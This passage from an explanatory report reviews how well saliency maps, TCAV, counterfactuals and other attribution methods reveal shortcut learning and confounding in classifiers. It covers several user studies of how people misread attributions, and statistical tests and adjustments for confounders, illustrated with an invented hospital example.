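A user who suspects the tag and checks an image containing it will usually see it highlighted, but the map also tends to highlight the tag when the model does not rely on it. For the dog pictures, the two values are almost the same, so a highlighted tag is hardly any evidence that the model relies on it. Guided backpropagation came closest to the ideal when the model relied on the tag, with similarities of 0.76 to 0.88, but it also produced some of the strongest false alarms. For the blur, all four methods did badly even though the researchers knew where to look. Adebayo and colleagues report that Zhou and colleagues also found attribution methods ineffective for non-visible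 artefacts.

The ideal map is a strict standard, because a model can switch classes whenever a tag is present and still use the shape of the hand, and a faithful map would then highlight both. This could explain some of the low values for spurious models, but not the high values for normal models.

An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may examine only images without it. To simulate this, the researchers compared the maps of spurious and normal models on unaltered images. If the maps look alike, the engineer can't use them to detect the shortcut. With the tag as the planted shortcut, the similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.32 to 0.42 for the other three methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that an engineer could not detect the shortcut with any of the methods. By their own scale, however, the lower range is mostly weak similarity, so the maps did differ for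 three of the four methods. This difference may not help an engineer, because two normal models trained from different random starting values might also produce different maps. Without that comparison, the lower figures are hard to interpret.

The researchers also tested two other types of explanation. TCAV, a concept method, measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images, such as "hospital tag". It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, but it missed the blur. The scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, did not reveal the problem. Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. When a spurious model classified a tagged image, more of the listed images also had tags, but a user would have to choose a tagged image and notice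 the pattern.

### Two hundred users

Similarity between images is only a rough substitute for what people notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated whether they would recommend each dog-breed model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told a random half of them about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images, or, in a control condition, only the predictions.

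For the spurious models, the median rating with predictions alone was 4, whether or not participants had been warned. With saliency maps it was 3 in both groups. Only participants who had both the warning and the TCAV scores clearly rejected the spurious models, with a median of 2.

Uninformed participants who saw maps gave normal models a median rating of 4 and spurious ones a median of 3, so the maps seem to have made people somewhat more doubtful. However, a rating of 3 would not reliably keep a defective model out of use. Surprisingly, the warning to look for a spurious signal did not lower the ratings any further among people with maps. The study measured willingness to recommend a model and did not ask participants why they thought a tag might predict a breed, so it covers whether people detect shortcuts, not how they explain them.

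### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Adebayo and colleagues' false alarms raise the possibility that a saliency map highlights a tag mainly because it stands out in the picture. To test this, Clark and colleagues took 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the confounded version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent white logo near the top. In the balanced version, half the pictures of each animal had the logo, so it carried no information about the animal. The third version had no logos.

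They trained 25 convolutional neural networks on each version, combining five random splits of the data with five random starting points. The average areas under the ROC curve confirm that the confounded models used the watermark:

| Training images | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
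| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded models lost 0.13 when the watermark stopped predicting the animal. The balanced models did equally well on all three test sets.

The researchers then made two copies of every test image, one with the watermark and one without, and applied five attribution methods: integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a fast approximation to Shapley values), two variants of LRP, and an older method called deconvolution. They measured the relative importance of the watermarked area, or RIW. If $a_i$ is the size of the attribution to pixel $i$, ignoring its sign, $W$ is the set of 1,983 pixels that the logo covers, and $D$ is the number of pixels in the image, then

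$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} a_i}$$

A value of 1 means that pixels in this area receive as much attribution as the average pixel, and 2 means twice as much.

If attribution reflected what a model had learned about the label, the area should score high for the confounded models and much lower for the others. Clark and colleagues also ran a comparison that involved no model at all. A Laplace filter, a standard tool for finding edges, adds up the brightness of a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the brightness of the pixel itself. On a uniform surface with a brightness of 0.2, the result is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. If one neighbour belongs to a white logo and has a brightness of 0.8, the result is 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6. The filter therefore marks outlines and has no information about cats or dogs. These are the average values of RIW for cat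 pictures, with integrated gradients as the attribution method:

| Source of the map | Watermark in the picture | No watermark in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded models | 1.89 | 1.11 |
| Balanced models | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Models trained without watermarks | 2.44 | 1.17 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.07 |

The watermark received a lot of attribution in every model, and the most in models trained without watermarked pictures. The results were similar when the researchers put the watermark in a random position in each picture.

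To summarise the pattern across images, the researchers calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in RIW that a given factor explains. Across all the models, whether the test image contained a watermark explained 45% to 67% of this variation, depending on the attribution method. Whether the model was trained on the confounded or the balanced collection explained only 2% to 3%. When the researchers included the models trained without watermarks, the training collection explained 8% to 31%, but this was largely because the watermark received more attribution in those models than in the others.

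### Brightness and the reference image

Watermarks add sharp edges to a picture and also make it brighter. To separate the two effects, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour code reversed, storing white as 0 and black as 1. The pictures looked the same, the edge filter gave the same result, and the models were as accurate as before. But with Gradient SHAP and one LRP variant, the watermark now lowered the attribution to its area instead of raising it. Integrated gradients also gave lower values for the confounded and balanced models. Deconvolution and the other LRP variant still gave the watermark more attribution, as an edge detector would.

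A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. For a linear model and an all-black reference image, integrated gradients scores each pixel by multiplying its weight by its brightness. If two pixels have weights of +0.5 and −0.5 and both have a brightness of 0.2, their scores are +0.1 and −0.1. A watermark that raises the brightness of both to 0.8 changes the scores to +0.4 and −0.4. The prediction stays the same because the two effects cancel, but the total attribution, ignoring signs, rises from 0.2 to 0.8. If the colour code is reversed, the pixels have values of 0.8 without the watermark and 0.2 with it, so adding the watermark lowers the total from 0.8 to 0.2.

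Each score in this example correctly measures how much a pixel contributes compared with a black pixel or, in the reversed code, a white one. It becomes a wrong attribution if the reader takes it to mean that the model has learned to use the watermark to recognise dogs.

Clark and colleagues found a similar dependence in a second experiment, in which the planted feature, lightness, had no outline. They used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, with colours stored as hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. Models trained on the confounded version relied heavily on lightness, and their area under the ROC curve fell from 0.97 on confounded pictures to 0.64 on balanced ones.

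The researchers compared the attribution to the lightness values with the average for all three colour values. Four of the five methods gave lightness a larger share for brighter test pictures and a smaller share for darker ones, whichever version the model had trained on. A confounded model should treat brightness as evidence for a vehicle and darkness as evidence for an animal, so a useful method would give lightness a larger share in both cases. Only deconvolution did this, and only for the confounded models, as it should. But deconvolution had failed to separate confounded from balanced models in the watermark experiment, so this result is not enough to recommend it in general.

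### Checking reliance before looking for a cause

Given these results, a reader needs evidence that the model relies on a feature before asking why that feature predicts the label. Otherwise, a hospital might investigate why a certain scanner's mark is linked to pneumonia when the model never learned that link and the attribution map highlights the mark because it is bright.

Editing an image can often supply this evidence, as when DeGrave and colleagues swapped markers between X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score does the same for a whole set of images. Editing works well for a mark with clear borders, but it is much harder for a scanner's effect on every pixel because researchers may not know what to remove. Even a successful edit does not show why the feature predicts the label.

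Clark and colleagues also recommend re-examining studies in which attribution seemed to work. Brain lesions and cancer cells often stand out from the surrounding tissue, so an attribution map could highlight them correctly simply because they stand out. The methods may also look better than they are on benchmarks with bright artificial lesions.

### The case for saliency maps

Some of Clark and colleagues' evidence is compatible with accurate attributions. Models trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on ordinary pictures but 0.87 and 0.85 on the two watermarked test sets, so the unfamiliar logo disrupted their predictions, and some of the attribution to it may correctly reflect this. The balanced models may have used the watermark as a suppressor, subtracting it to recover the image of the animal underneath. In both cases, the map would correctly show that the model responds to the watermark,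 and the mistake would be to infer that the model had learned to associate it with dogs.

RIW also ignores signs, so it cannot distinguish a watermark that consistently pushes predictions toward "dog" from one whose effects cancel out. A map that shows positive and negative scores in different colours might reveal the difference. Clark and colleagues used one standard network design in each experiment, left the attribution methods at their default settings, and did not control the information in the animals themselves. They argue that tuning a method until it highlights what people expect would make it useless for finding anything unexpected.

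Their experiment also differs from the case it is meant to challenge. The model that relied on the horse tag was a Fisher vector classifier, not a convolutional network. On the same pictures, the neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider, and the edits confirmed that the network ignored the tag. The tag's prominence cannot explain this difference, because both models received the same image. But the two models process images very differently, so one successful comparison is weak evidence of how often a map would separate two networks of the same design.

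Combining saliency maps from many images could make them more reliable. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy, a procedure that groups images with similar saliency maps so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of maps. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures, it produced four groups. Maps in one group highlighted the horse and rider, and maps in another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. Maps in the remaining two highlighted the source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

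SpRAy also found a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they inspected the neural network's maps by hand. The network accepted only square images, so they had padded the borders of the others. The padding in aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. This is some of the best evidence for attribution methods, because a plain blue strip has few edges for a map to highlight and the researchers were not looking for it. It is also a clear example of an unrecorded collection condition, since the researchers had introduced the signal while preparing the data.

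SpRAy could still produce false alarms. If maps highlight any prominent tag, pictures with tags may form a group even when the model doesn't use the tags. The groups therefore only suggest what to edit.

Averaging has a similar limit, since it exposes the difference only to an analyst who has both confounded and balanced models. All five methods gave the watermark slightly more attribution in the confounded models. This difference explained little of the variation between images, but with 1,440 test images it was far too consistent to be chance. An analyst who has only the confounded model sees an average of 1.89, without the balanced model's 1.72 for comparison.

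Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied to Adebayo and colleagues, first criticising the similarity measure. On simple images of hearts and ovals, an ideal map scored 1.00 for detecting a known artefact, but a map of random noise scored 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had found values near zero for pairs of random images, so the problem may depend on the images. Still, the result is a reason not to read much into small differences between similarity scores.

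Cardozo and colleagues then replaced the human user with a classifier. For each of three artefacts (a square, a stripe and faint noise over the whole image), they trained 100 models that relied on the artefact and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on maps from 70 models of each kind to recognise which kind had produced a map, and tested it on maps from the other 30. With integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one collection of simple shapes and 99% to 100% on another, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second collection, it was almost as accurate for pictures that lacked the artefact and did not belong to the class linked with it, although the researchers could see no clue in those maps.

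So a map can contain a lot of information about a model's reliance on a shortcut even when people cannot see it, which counts against the idea that maps depend only on the image. This does not conflict with Clark and colleagues' measurements, because the classifier could use patterns anywhere in the map, whereas RIW measures only the total in one area. But the classifier needed 140 models with known answers for each artefact, and to train them the researchers had to know the artefact in advance, which the engineer with the knee model does not. The method might help to screen for familiar problems such as hospital tags, but whether it works on an artefact it was not trained on would need a separate test.

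All these planted features are also simpler than many real collection conditions. A tag occupies one place and follows a known rule, whereas a hospital's scanners, patients and routines can vary together. Adebayo and colleagues mention an experiment in which Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in text and found that an attribution method's success depended on the task and the type of shortcut.

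## Studies of what people infer from attributions

Experiments with planted confounders can show whether an attribution reveals a shortcut. To find out whether readers then mistake the shortcut for a cause, researchers have to show people explanations and ask what they conclude. A reader who goes from a score to a causal belief works out what the model used, guesses which way the feature pushes the prediction, thinks of a reason why the feature predicts the label, and perhaps acts on that reason. Most experiments test only one of these steps.

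### Rating highlighted words

Even reading a word's importance from its shading is harder than it looks. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews. The researchers assigned each word a shade of red at random, so the shade did not depend on the word, but they presented the shading as showing how much each word had mattered to a model that judged whether the review was positive or negative. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, from 1 to 7.

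Shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people mostly read the map as intended. But for words of the same shade, ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, and were lower in long sentences. Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning also got higher ratings than neutral ones. Schuff and colleagues think participants partly answered the easier question of which words they would have relied on themselves.

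The researchers repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, and then with 60 new participants and real integrated-gradients scores from a sentiment model. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies. The effect of a word's emotional meaning did not reappear with the real scores, and the German study did not test it. The evidence that people project their own judgment onto the model is therefore weaker. Replacing the shading with bars of different heights removed the effect of word length, but most of the other distortions remained.

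Schuff and colleagues asked participants for ratings, not explanations, and their statistical results concern the ratings. But Qu and colleagues cite the work as finding that participants made up incorrect explanations of why the highlighted words were predictive, which would be very close to the error in the asthma case. The closest evidence for this is in participants' optional comments. One person gave the word "it" the top rating and remarked that the word meant nothing outside its phrase, so the AI must be judging it by itself. A German participant gave a verb a 5 because the verb gives the sentence its meaning.

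These two people found reasons for meaningless shading, but their reasons were about how the model or language works, not why a word would go with positive reviews. Others distrusted the shading. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3, unsure why a full stop would be important. The comments show that some people rationalise a meaningless attribution, but not how common this is.

### What a bar chart leaves out

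The next step is to guess which way a feature pushes the prediction. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people notice when an explanation does not contain this information. Their participants were 200 British crowdworkers, 79% of whom reported no or negligible knowledge of machine learning. Each participant saw explanations of either a logistic regression or a decision tree that predicted disease risk from measurements such as glucose, insulin and body mass index. The researchers chose these models because they are simple enough to explain exactly, so any misunderstanding would come from the reader rather than from an inaccurate explanation.

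Everyone saw four kinds of explanation:

- a bar chart of each feature's importance to the model as a whole
- a map of how the prediction changes when two features change
- a counterfactual, which describes a change in the person's measurements that would have led to a different prediction
- the model itself, as an equation or a tree.

For each one, participants judged whether two statements were true, false or impossible to infer from the explanation. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them.

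With the bar chart, a typical answerable statement was that the model used all seven features and that glucose was the most important. The unanswerable one was that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. For the logistic regression, the length of a bar depended on the size of a coefficient but not its sign, so a feature that raises the risk would have the same length of bar as one that lowers it equally strongly.

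On the answerable statements about the bar chart, 68% of participants were right. Far fewer recognised that the chart could not settle the other statement. The regression coefficients reported by Xuan and colleagues imply a figure of about 20%, which they found to be significantly lower than the 39% for counterfactuals. Random choice among the three answers would have been right a third of the time, so people using the bar chart were not simply guessing.

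Participants who answered "true" may have been using what they already knew. Many people have heard that a high body mass index goes with diabetes, and another item in the study shows that the logistic regression did associate the two. These participants could therefore have been right about body mass index but wrong about the chart. Readers of the asthma score would be doing something similar if they used their knowledge of the lungs to supply a mechanism that the score does not contain.

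The format of the quiz may also have contributed. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" on fewer than two of the eight questions, although it was the correct answer to four. People who expect every quiz question to have a definite answer will avoid that option, whatever they think of the chart.

More worryingly, participants who were wrong about the unanswerable statement about the bar chart were significantly more confident than those who were right. This is partly to be expected, since people may choose "cannot infer", the correct answer, because they feel unsure. But when Xuan and colleagues divided participants by their average confidence, the least confident quarter chose that option only slightly more often than the rest. Participants who saw the bar chart were also about as confident about the unanswerable statement as about the answerable one, whereas with the other three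 explanations they were less confident about the unanswerable one.

Understanding an explanation also did not protect people from reading too much into it. Participants who did well on the answerable statements did not do significantly better on the unanswerable ones. Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading, because participants did best on the answerable statements and worst on the unanswerable ones when they used the bar chart and the two-feature map. This is a lot to conclude from four explanations, and the unanswerable statements also differed between them. With the bar chart, participants had to judge the direction of an effect, and with the map they had to judge whether the two features shown were the most important.

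All of these mistakes were about the model, not the world. They are also easy to correct, since a chart with signed scores, like the Shapley values in earlier sections, would show the direction of each feature's effect on a prediction. Xuan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, combining explanations so that each supplies what another lacks. Such combinations still could not distinguish the site world from the sleep world.

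### From a prediction to advice

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, examined beliefs about the world directly, using counterfactual explanations such as "if Tom's salary had been £30,000, the bank's system would have offered him a loan". Psychologists have found that people often use such sentences to express causes. In one experiment that Tešić and Hahn describe, a runner took a painkiller that caused fatigue and lost a race. People blamed the painkiller more if a drug without that side effect was also available, because choosing it would have prevented the fatigue.

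A counterfactual about a model can be true when the same statement about the world is false. If a model has learned to associate office plants with high pay, changing Tom's entry from "no plant" to "plant" may raise his predicted pay, even though buying him a plant would not raise his actual pay.

In their first experiment, Tešić and Hahn asked 93 people in Britain and Ireland to advise a friend called Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They chose nine features, some of which plausibly cause a higher salary (an advanced degree), some of which seem irrelevant (an office plant), and some of which are more likely to result from one (a penthouse apartment). They then assigned participants at random to three groups:

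1. The control group considered the features without hearing about any AI system.
2. The prediction group learned that an AI system used these features and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000.
3. The explanation group also read, for each feature, that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had had it.

For each feature, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they would expect people who have it to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of a higher salary. The first question measures belief in an association, and the second measures belief in the effect of an intervention.

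The explanation group recommended acting on the features significantly more than either of the other groups, and this held across the features. The control and prediction groups did not differ in their recommendations, so hearing only that an AI system used a feature was not enough to change the advice. Expectations differed between the control group and each of the two AI groups, but not significantly between the two AI groups. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the counterfactuals changed causal beliefs without changing how well people thought the features predicted salary.

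Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to the error this report covers, because participants based advice about the world on a statement about a model. Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the difference to the explanations. But the groups had only about 30 people each, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference in expectations between the two AI groups. If there was one, part of the change in advice might come from a stronger belief in the association, and an association is weak but legitimate evidence of a cause.

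It is also uncertain how far the result applies to feature attributions. The researchers told the prediction group that the importance of each feature to the system was unknown. The explanation group learned from an "if" sentence that each feature could change the prediction and in which direction. A Shapley value of +5 for an office plant would give much of the same information without the "if". Adding a fourth group that saw such scores would show whether the information or the wording changed people's advice.

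The experiment also didn't involve a collection condition, because Tešić and Hahn invented the features and the system's responses. There was no dataset and no true reason for participants to miss. Tešić and Hahn measured what people would recommend, but not what mechanism people had in mind. Someone who recommended expensive clothes might have thought that employers reward a smart appearance, or might simply have trusted the system.

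### A warning about correlation

With the remaining 271 of their 364 participants, Tešić and Hahn tested a correction modelled on research into misinformation and health warnings. The correction was a warning that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causal relationships. They report that it can weaken the effect of counterfactual explanations on causal beliefs.

This is encouraging because such a sentence takes little effort to add to a display. Tešić and Hahn's participants only had to refrain from drawing a conclusion, which is easier than the task in Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed study, where the warned users had to find a spurious signal themselves.

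However, readers cannot tell from a general warning which associations are causal. In the site world, the warning might stop managers from moving every draw to the daytime for no benefit, but in the sleep world it might stop them from making a change that would help. A warning can make readers less certain of a wrong explanation, but they need other information to find the right one. In the site world, for example, the warning would not lead anyone to ask about the site.

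### Explaining an odd word

Qu and colleagues tried to supply such information in an experiment with 300 participants, to help people understand why a word like "problems" predicts a positive review. They first trained a classifier on 200,000 Amazon reviews in each of five product categories, such as car products and pet supplies. From the most predictive words, they picked those whose sentiment would seem wrong or unclear to people.

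To find these words, they used a language model to estimate whether a word sounds positive or negative. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with participants' judgments of 600 words. A program could therefore flag attributions that are likely to puzzle readers, but it would miss shortcuts that sound plausible, which readers have less reason to question.

Each participant then received four puzzling words. For each, they judged whether it predicted a positive or a negative review, listed situations in which reviewers might use it that way, and decided whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. One group of 50, who had no help, judged the sentiment correctly half the time and got both the sentiment and the strength of the evidence right in only a quarter of their answers, which is what guessing would produce.

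The other five groups, also of 50 people each, had one or two of three aids. The first was a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word. The second was a list of 25 positive and 25 negative reviews that contained it. The third was a short list of typical phrases, such as "without any problems" for positive reviews and "problems since" for negative ones, each with a few sample reviews. The table shows which groups did significantly better than the group without help:

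| Aid | Judging the sentiment | Accepting the word as strong evidence | Listing valid situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pie chart | Better | Better | No clear difference |
| Reviews | No clear difference | Better | Better |
| Phrases | Better | No clear difference | Better |
| Reviews and pie chart | Better | Better | No clear difference |
| Phrases and pie chart | Better | Better | Better |

Only the combination of phrases and pie chart improved all three results. Both combinations also led participants to rate the system as more understandable, helpful and trustworthy. None of the aids made participants more confident in their answers.

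The pie chart alone persuaded people that a word was strong evidence, but did not help them describe how reviewers use it. Qu and colleagues see this as a possible harm, because people may accept that a model is doing the right thing without understanding why. This result matters most for causal misreadings, because accurate information about an association can make a feature more convincing without giving readers a better idea of where the association comes from.

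### Agreement with the model is not understanding

The measures in this experiment would be seriously limited if the word were a shortcut. Qu and colleagues counted a judgment as correct if it agreed with the classifier, and the right answer to whether the word was strong evidence was always yes. This makes sense for "problems", because removing any of the chosen words made the classifier significantly less accurate. But if the same scoring were used for the Chicago hotel reviews, participants would be marked right for accepting "Chicago" as strong evidence of a fake review, and wrong for rejecting it because they suspected it only reflected the paid writers' assignment.

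The situations participants listed are better evidence of understanding, but they do not show that anyone found the true reason either. Qu and colleagues accepted a situation as valid if it was relevant to product reviews, contained the word and fitted the sentiment the participant had chosen, so a participant could choose the wrong sentiment and still list valid situations for it. The coding also required judgment, and three of the researchers reached only moderate agreement on a sample before one of them coded the rest of the 3,447 situations.

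Most of these situations (3,030) were examples of how a reviewer might use the word. In another 347, participants described the word's meaning or typical use, for instance that "heavy" means sturdy. Only 56 were about what a reviewer intends by writing the word. One participant observed that people are not usually happy just because something works.

This last kind of reasoning is the most useful for finding a collection condition, because it concerns how the data came to exist. The small number does not prove that people rarely think this way, since the instructions invited phrases and sentences as well as explanations. Still, it suggests that an interface would have to ask readers directly about the origin of the data to get them to consider it.

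### When training examples contain the reason

Training examples helped in this study because the reasons were usually visible in the reviews. The word "minutes" predicts a positive review of a car product, because buyers report installing it in only minutes, and a negative review of a pet product, because buyers complain that it broke within minutes. The classifier receives single words, but a person can read the surrounding phrase and see what the word refers to.

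An unrecorded condition may leave no such trace. For example, someone reading the fake hotel reviews would not learn what instructions the paid writers received. In the invented hospital, a list of patients with night draws would show many ill people, but not that most of them were on the ward.

Showing readers example phrases, reviews or pictures can still help if the condition left a mark on the data, such as the source tags on the horse pictures. But a reader who finds a satisfying reason in the examples may see no need to look for another outside the dataset.

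### Readers with more knowledge

Most participants in these studies had no special knowledge of machine learning or of the model's subject. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, more educated participants were slightly better at recognising what an explanation left out. Neither a technical background nor knowledge of machine learning had a significant effect. The result for machine learning knowledge is weak evidence about experts, because only seven of the 200 participants claimed even moderate knowledge and none claimed more.

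Subject knowledge could help or hinder people in inferring the cause behind an attribution. The doctors in the pneumonia project could explain how hospitals treated asthma patients, which crowdworkers could not have done. But specialists can also think of a biological mechanism more easily than laypeople can. For example, researchers at first thought the body clock caused the daily variation in intensive-care patients' blood glucose. An expert who sees an attribution that matches such a mechanism has little reason to ask how staff took the measurements.

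Attributions that do not fit what people know seem to cause a different problem. Qu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which pathologists became confused and doubted themselves when they did not understand or agree with the examples a system gave as explanations. In another, participants said they ignored highlighted sentences when they could not see why those sentences mattered. People who ignore a strange attribution will not draw a false causal conclusion from it, but they may miss a sign that the model relies on a shortcut.

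None of these experiments showed people a correct attribution while hiding the condition that produced the association. A study could do this using the invented hospital. Researchers would show everyone the score of +18.75 points for a night draw, but tell only a random half that the hospital has a ward and a clinic with different schedules. They would ask participants to explain the score in their own words before showing them any possible answers, because a list that included the site would reveal the reason. They would then ask whether moving the draws to the daytime would prevent illness, and what else participants would want to know before deciding. Answers to the last question would show whether people without the site information realise that something is missing in time to avoid the error.

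## Tests and adjustments for confounding

A reader can often test whether something other than the hour explains why night draws predict illness. But in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues (2024) concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them. They reviewed 173 papers and analysed 37 of them that dealt with finding or reducing shortcuts. Their conclusion is an informed judgment, not a measured rate, because papers about shortcuts are not a sample of the whole field.

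The choice of test depends on whether the data has a column for the collection condition, someone only suspects the condition, or nobody has thought of it.

### Checking a recorded condition

If the dataset has a column for the condition, the quickest check is to predict the label from that column alone. In the invented hospital with a ward and a clinic, a model given only the site has an area under the ROC curve of 0.77, compared with 0.66 for a model given only the hour. A condition that predicts the label this well could account for much of a model's accuracy. In the hip-fracture study, for example, the scanner, the date and other hospital-process variables predicted fractures better than the X-rays did.

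A further check is to predict the condition from the features. In the invented hospital, 350 of the 400 night draws come from the ward, so the hour is a good predictor of the site. If a condition passes both checks, a model could use it as a shortcut, but the checks do not show whether the model actually uses it.

### Comparing patients from the same site

Stratification compares patients only with others who share the same value of the condition. The analyst then averages the two sites' risks for each hour, weighting each site by its share of all patients. Since the hour makes no difference to risk within either site, the adjusted risk is 35% for both night and day draws, and the original gap of 31.25 points disappears.

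Matching does the same by choosing which patients to compare. An analyst could pair each ill patient with a well patient from the same site, which gives 200 pairs on the ward and 50 at the clinic. The ill and well groups, each with 250 patients, then have 145 night draws each, and a model that uses only the hour does no better than guessing. When Badgeley and colleagues matched hip patients in this way, their fracture detector also did no better than guessing.

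Matching uses only half of the hospital's 1,000 patients. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) warns that selecting patients this way can also make a model look better than it is if it discards the hard cases. Neither method works if the condition and the label coincide, as in the COVID-19 collections that took all their positive images from one source.

### A site record that is right 80% of the time

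Now suppose that the site column is wrong for one patient in five, at random. The recorded ward then contains 400 ward patients and 100 clinic patients, and the recorded clinic contains the reverse. Of the 350 ward patients with night draws, 280 appear under the ward, along with 10 of the 50 clinic patients with night draws. That makes 290 patients, of whom 168 + 1 = 169 are ill. The same calculation gives the other rows:

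| Recorded site and hour | Patients | Ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward, night | 290 | 169 | 58.3% |
| Ward, day | 210 | 81 | 38.6% |
| Clinic, night | 110 | 46 | 41.8% |
| Clinic, day | 390 | 54 | 13.8% |

Each recorded site still has half of the patients, so the adjusted risks are

$$\text{Night:}\quad 0.5 \times 58.3\% + 0.5 \times 41.8\% \approx 50.0\%$$

$$\text{Day:}\quad 0.5 \times 38.6\% + 0.5 \times 13.8\% \approx 26.2\%$$

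Adjusting for recorded site leaves about 23.8 of the original 31.25 points, because the hour of the draw still predicts the true site among patients with the same recorded site. Among patients recorded on the ward, 97% of those with night draws were actually there, compared with 57% of those with day draws. Even if the record were right 95% of the time, about 9.5 points would remain. Labeling the remaining gap "adjusted for site" would probably persuade readers that night draws are harmful.

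### Permutation tests

Stratification gets difficult when the condition is a continuous quantity, such as how much a patient moved in a scanner. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) proposes a test that covers such cases and needs only the label, the model's predictions and the condition.

A simple correlation between predictions and site would not be enough. Illness is more common on the ward, so even a perfect model would predict it more often there. The partial confounder test instead examines whether the predictions $\hat{y}$ still depend on the condition $c$ among cases with the same label $y$. Its null hypothesis is that they do not:

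$$H_0:\quad \hat{y} \perp c \mid y$$

The test has four steps:

1. Estimate how the condition depends on the label.
2. Shuffle the condition among the cases many times, in a way that preserves this dependence.
3. After each shuffle, measure how strongly the condition is associated with the predictions.
4. Take as the P value the share of shuffles in which the association is at least as strong as in the real data.

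With two sites and a yes-or-no label, this means shuffling the site among the ill patients and, separately, among the well ones. In the invented hospital, a typical shuffle would give about 48% night draws on the ward and 32% at the clinic. The real figures are 70% and 10%, so the test would detect that the model's predictions depend on the site.

Spisak also describes a full confounder test, whose null hypothesis is that the condition alone could explain the model's success. The P values of the two tests are easy to misread. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?*, which uses both tests, explains that a small P value indicates confounding in the partial test, but in the full test it indicates that the confounder does not entirely drive the model. For the model that uses the hour, the full test would not give a small P value, because the hour does not predict illness within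 either site.

In at least 94% of Spisak's simulations with 1,000 cases, the partial test detected a condition that explained about 4% of the variation in the predictions. With 50 cases, it missed a condition three times as strong in up to half of the simulations, so a large P value from a small study is only weak evidence against confounding.

Spisak then applied the test to models based on brain scans. One predicted the intelligence scores of 999 volunteers, and its predictions depended on when during the project each volunteer was scanned. Spisak suggests that different kinds of people may have volunteered as the project became better known, which would be a selection effect. Another, trained on 866 people from many centres, predicted autism, and its predictions depended on the imaging centre and on how much people moved in the scanner.

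Spisak tried two common corrections. Confound regression subtracts from each feature the part that the condition predicts, and ComBat is a harmonisation method designed to remove differences between batches or centres. Both seemed to work for the intelligence model. For the autism model, ComBat reduced the influence of the centre without removing it (P = 0.009), while the test detected no remaining influence after regression. Without such a test, a researcher would probably have assumed that ComBat had removed the centre's influence.

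A small P value can also occur when a model does not use clues to the site. If pneumonia is more severe in ward patients than in clinic patients, a model that uses only the lungs will predict pneumonia with higher probability for the ward cases. Its predictions then depend on the site even among patients with the same label, because "pneumonia" covers both mild and severe cases.

### Varying what the model encodes

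The partial confounder test leaves the model unchanged. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) instead trained many versions of a model, varying how much information each contained about an attribute. They mostly studied patients' age, which is not a collection condition, but one could apply the same method to a column for the scanner.

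A model trained to detect effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays also encoded some information about patients' ages, although nobody had trained it to. Using the features it had learned, another model could estimate age with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the average age and 6.4 years for a network trained specifically on age.

To find out whether the age information mattered, Brown and colleagues trained 125 models with an extra output for age and a setting that determined whether training strengthened or weakened that information. They checked whether models that encoded age more strongly also had error rates that varied more with patients' age. The two were weakly related in the original data (a rank correlation of magnitude 0.22). The relationship became much stronger (0.67) when they removed patients so that those with effusion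 were on average 11 years older than those without, and it disappeared when they balanced the ages.

Among models that could estimate age about equally well, with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data, but by 47% per decade after training on the biased data. Showing that a model encodes the scanner is therefore only weak evidence that it uses the scanner to make predictions.

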